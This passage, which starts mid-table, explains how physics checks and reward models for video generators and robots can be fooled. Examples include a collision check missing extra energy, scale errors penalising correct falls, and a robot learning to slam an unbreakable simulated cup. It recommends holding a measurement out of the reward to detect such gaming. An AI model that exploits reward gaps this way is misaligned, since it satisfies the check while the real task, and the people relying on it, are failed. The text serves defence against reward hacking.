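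| The object ends up in the right place | The robot used dangerous force on the way |
| A simulated body can stay close to the motion | The figure floats slightly above the floor |

The collision check can miss large errors. Suppose a ball moving at 1 metre per second hits a stationary ball of the same mass, then bounces back at 1 metre per second while the other moves forward at 2. The total momentum is correct, but the balls have five times as much kinetic energy as before. Adding an energy check would catch this error.

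Checking acceleration in a video also requires knowing the scale. If the software estimates that an object is 20% closer to the camera than it is, it will underestimate how far the object falls by 20%, and a correct fall will seem too slow. A reward based on that estimate would penalise correct videos and teach the generator to make objects fall too fast.

Simulators have gaps too. If a simulated cup can't break, a robot may learn to slam it down because the reward doesn't account for breakage.

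Combining ratings with physical checks may reduce errors, because each can catch some that the other misses. If a reward model accepts 10% of wrong clips, a physical check accepts 20%, and their errors are independent, 2% of wrong clips will pass both. But the two may miss the same errors, and training will favour any type of clip that reliably passes both. A developer should therefore keep at least one measurement out of the reward, such as force readings from a robot's gripper, and stop training if that measurement gets worse while the reward keeps rising.
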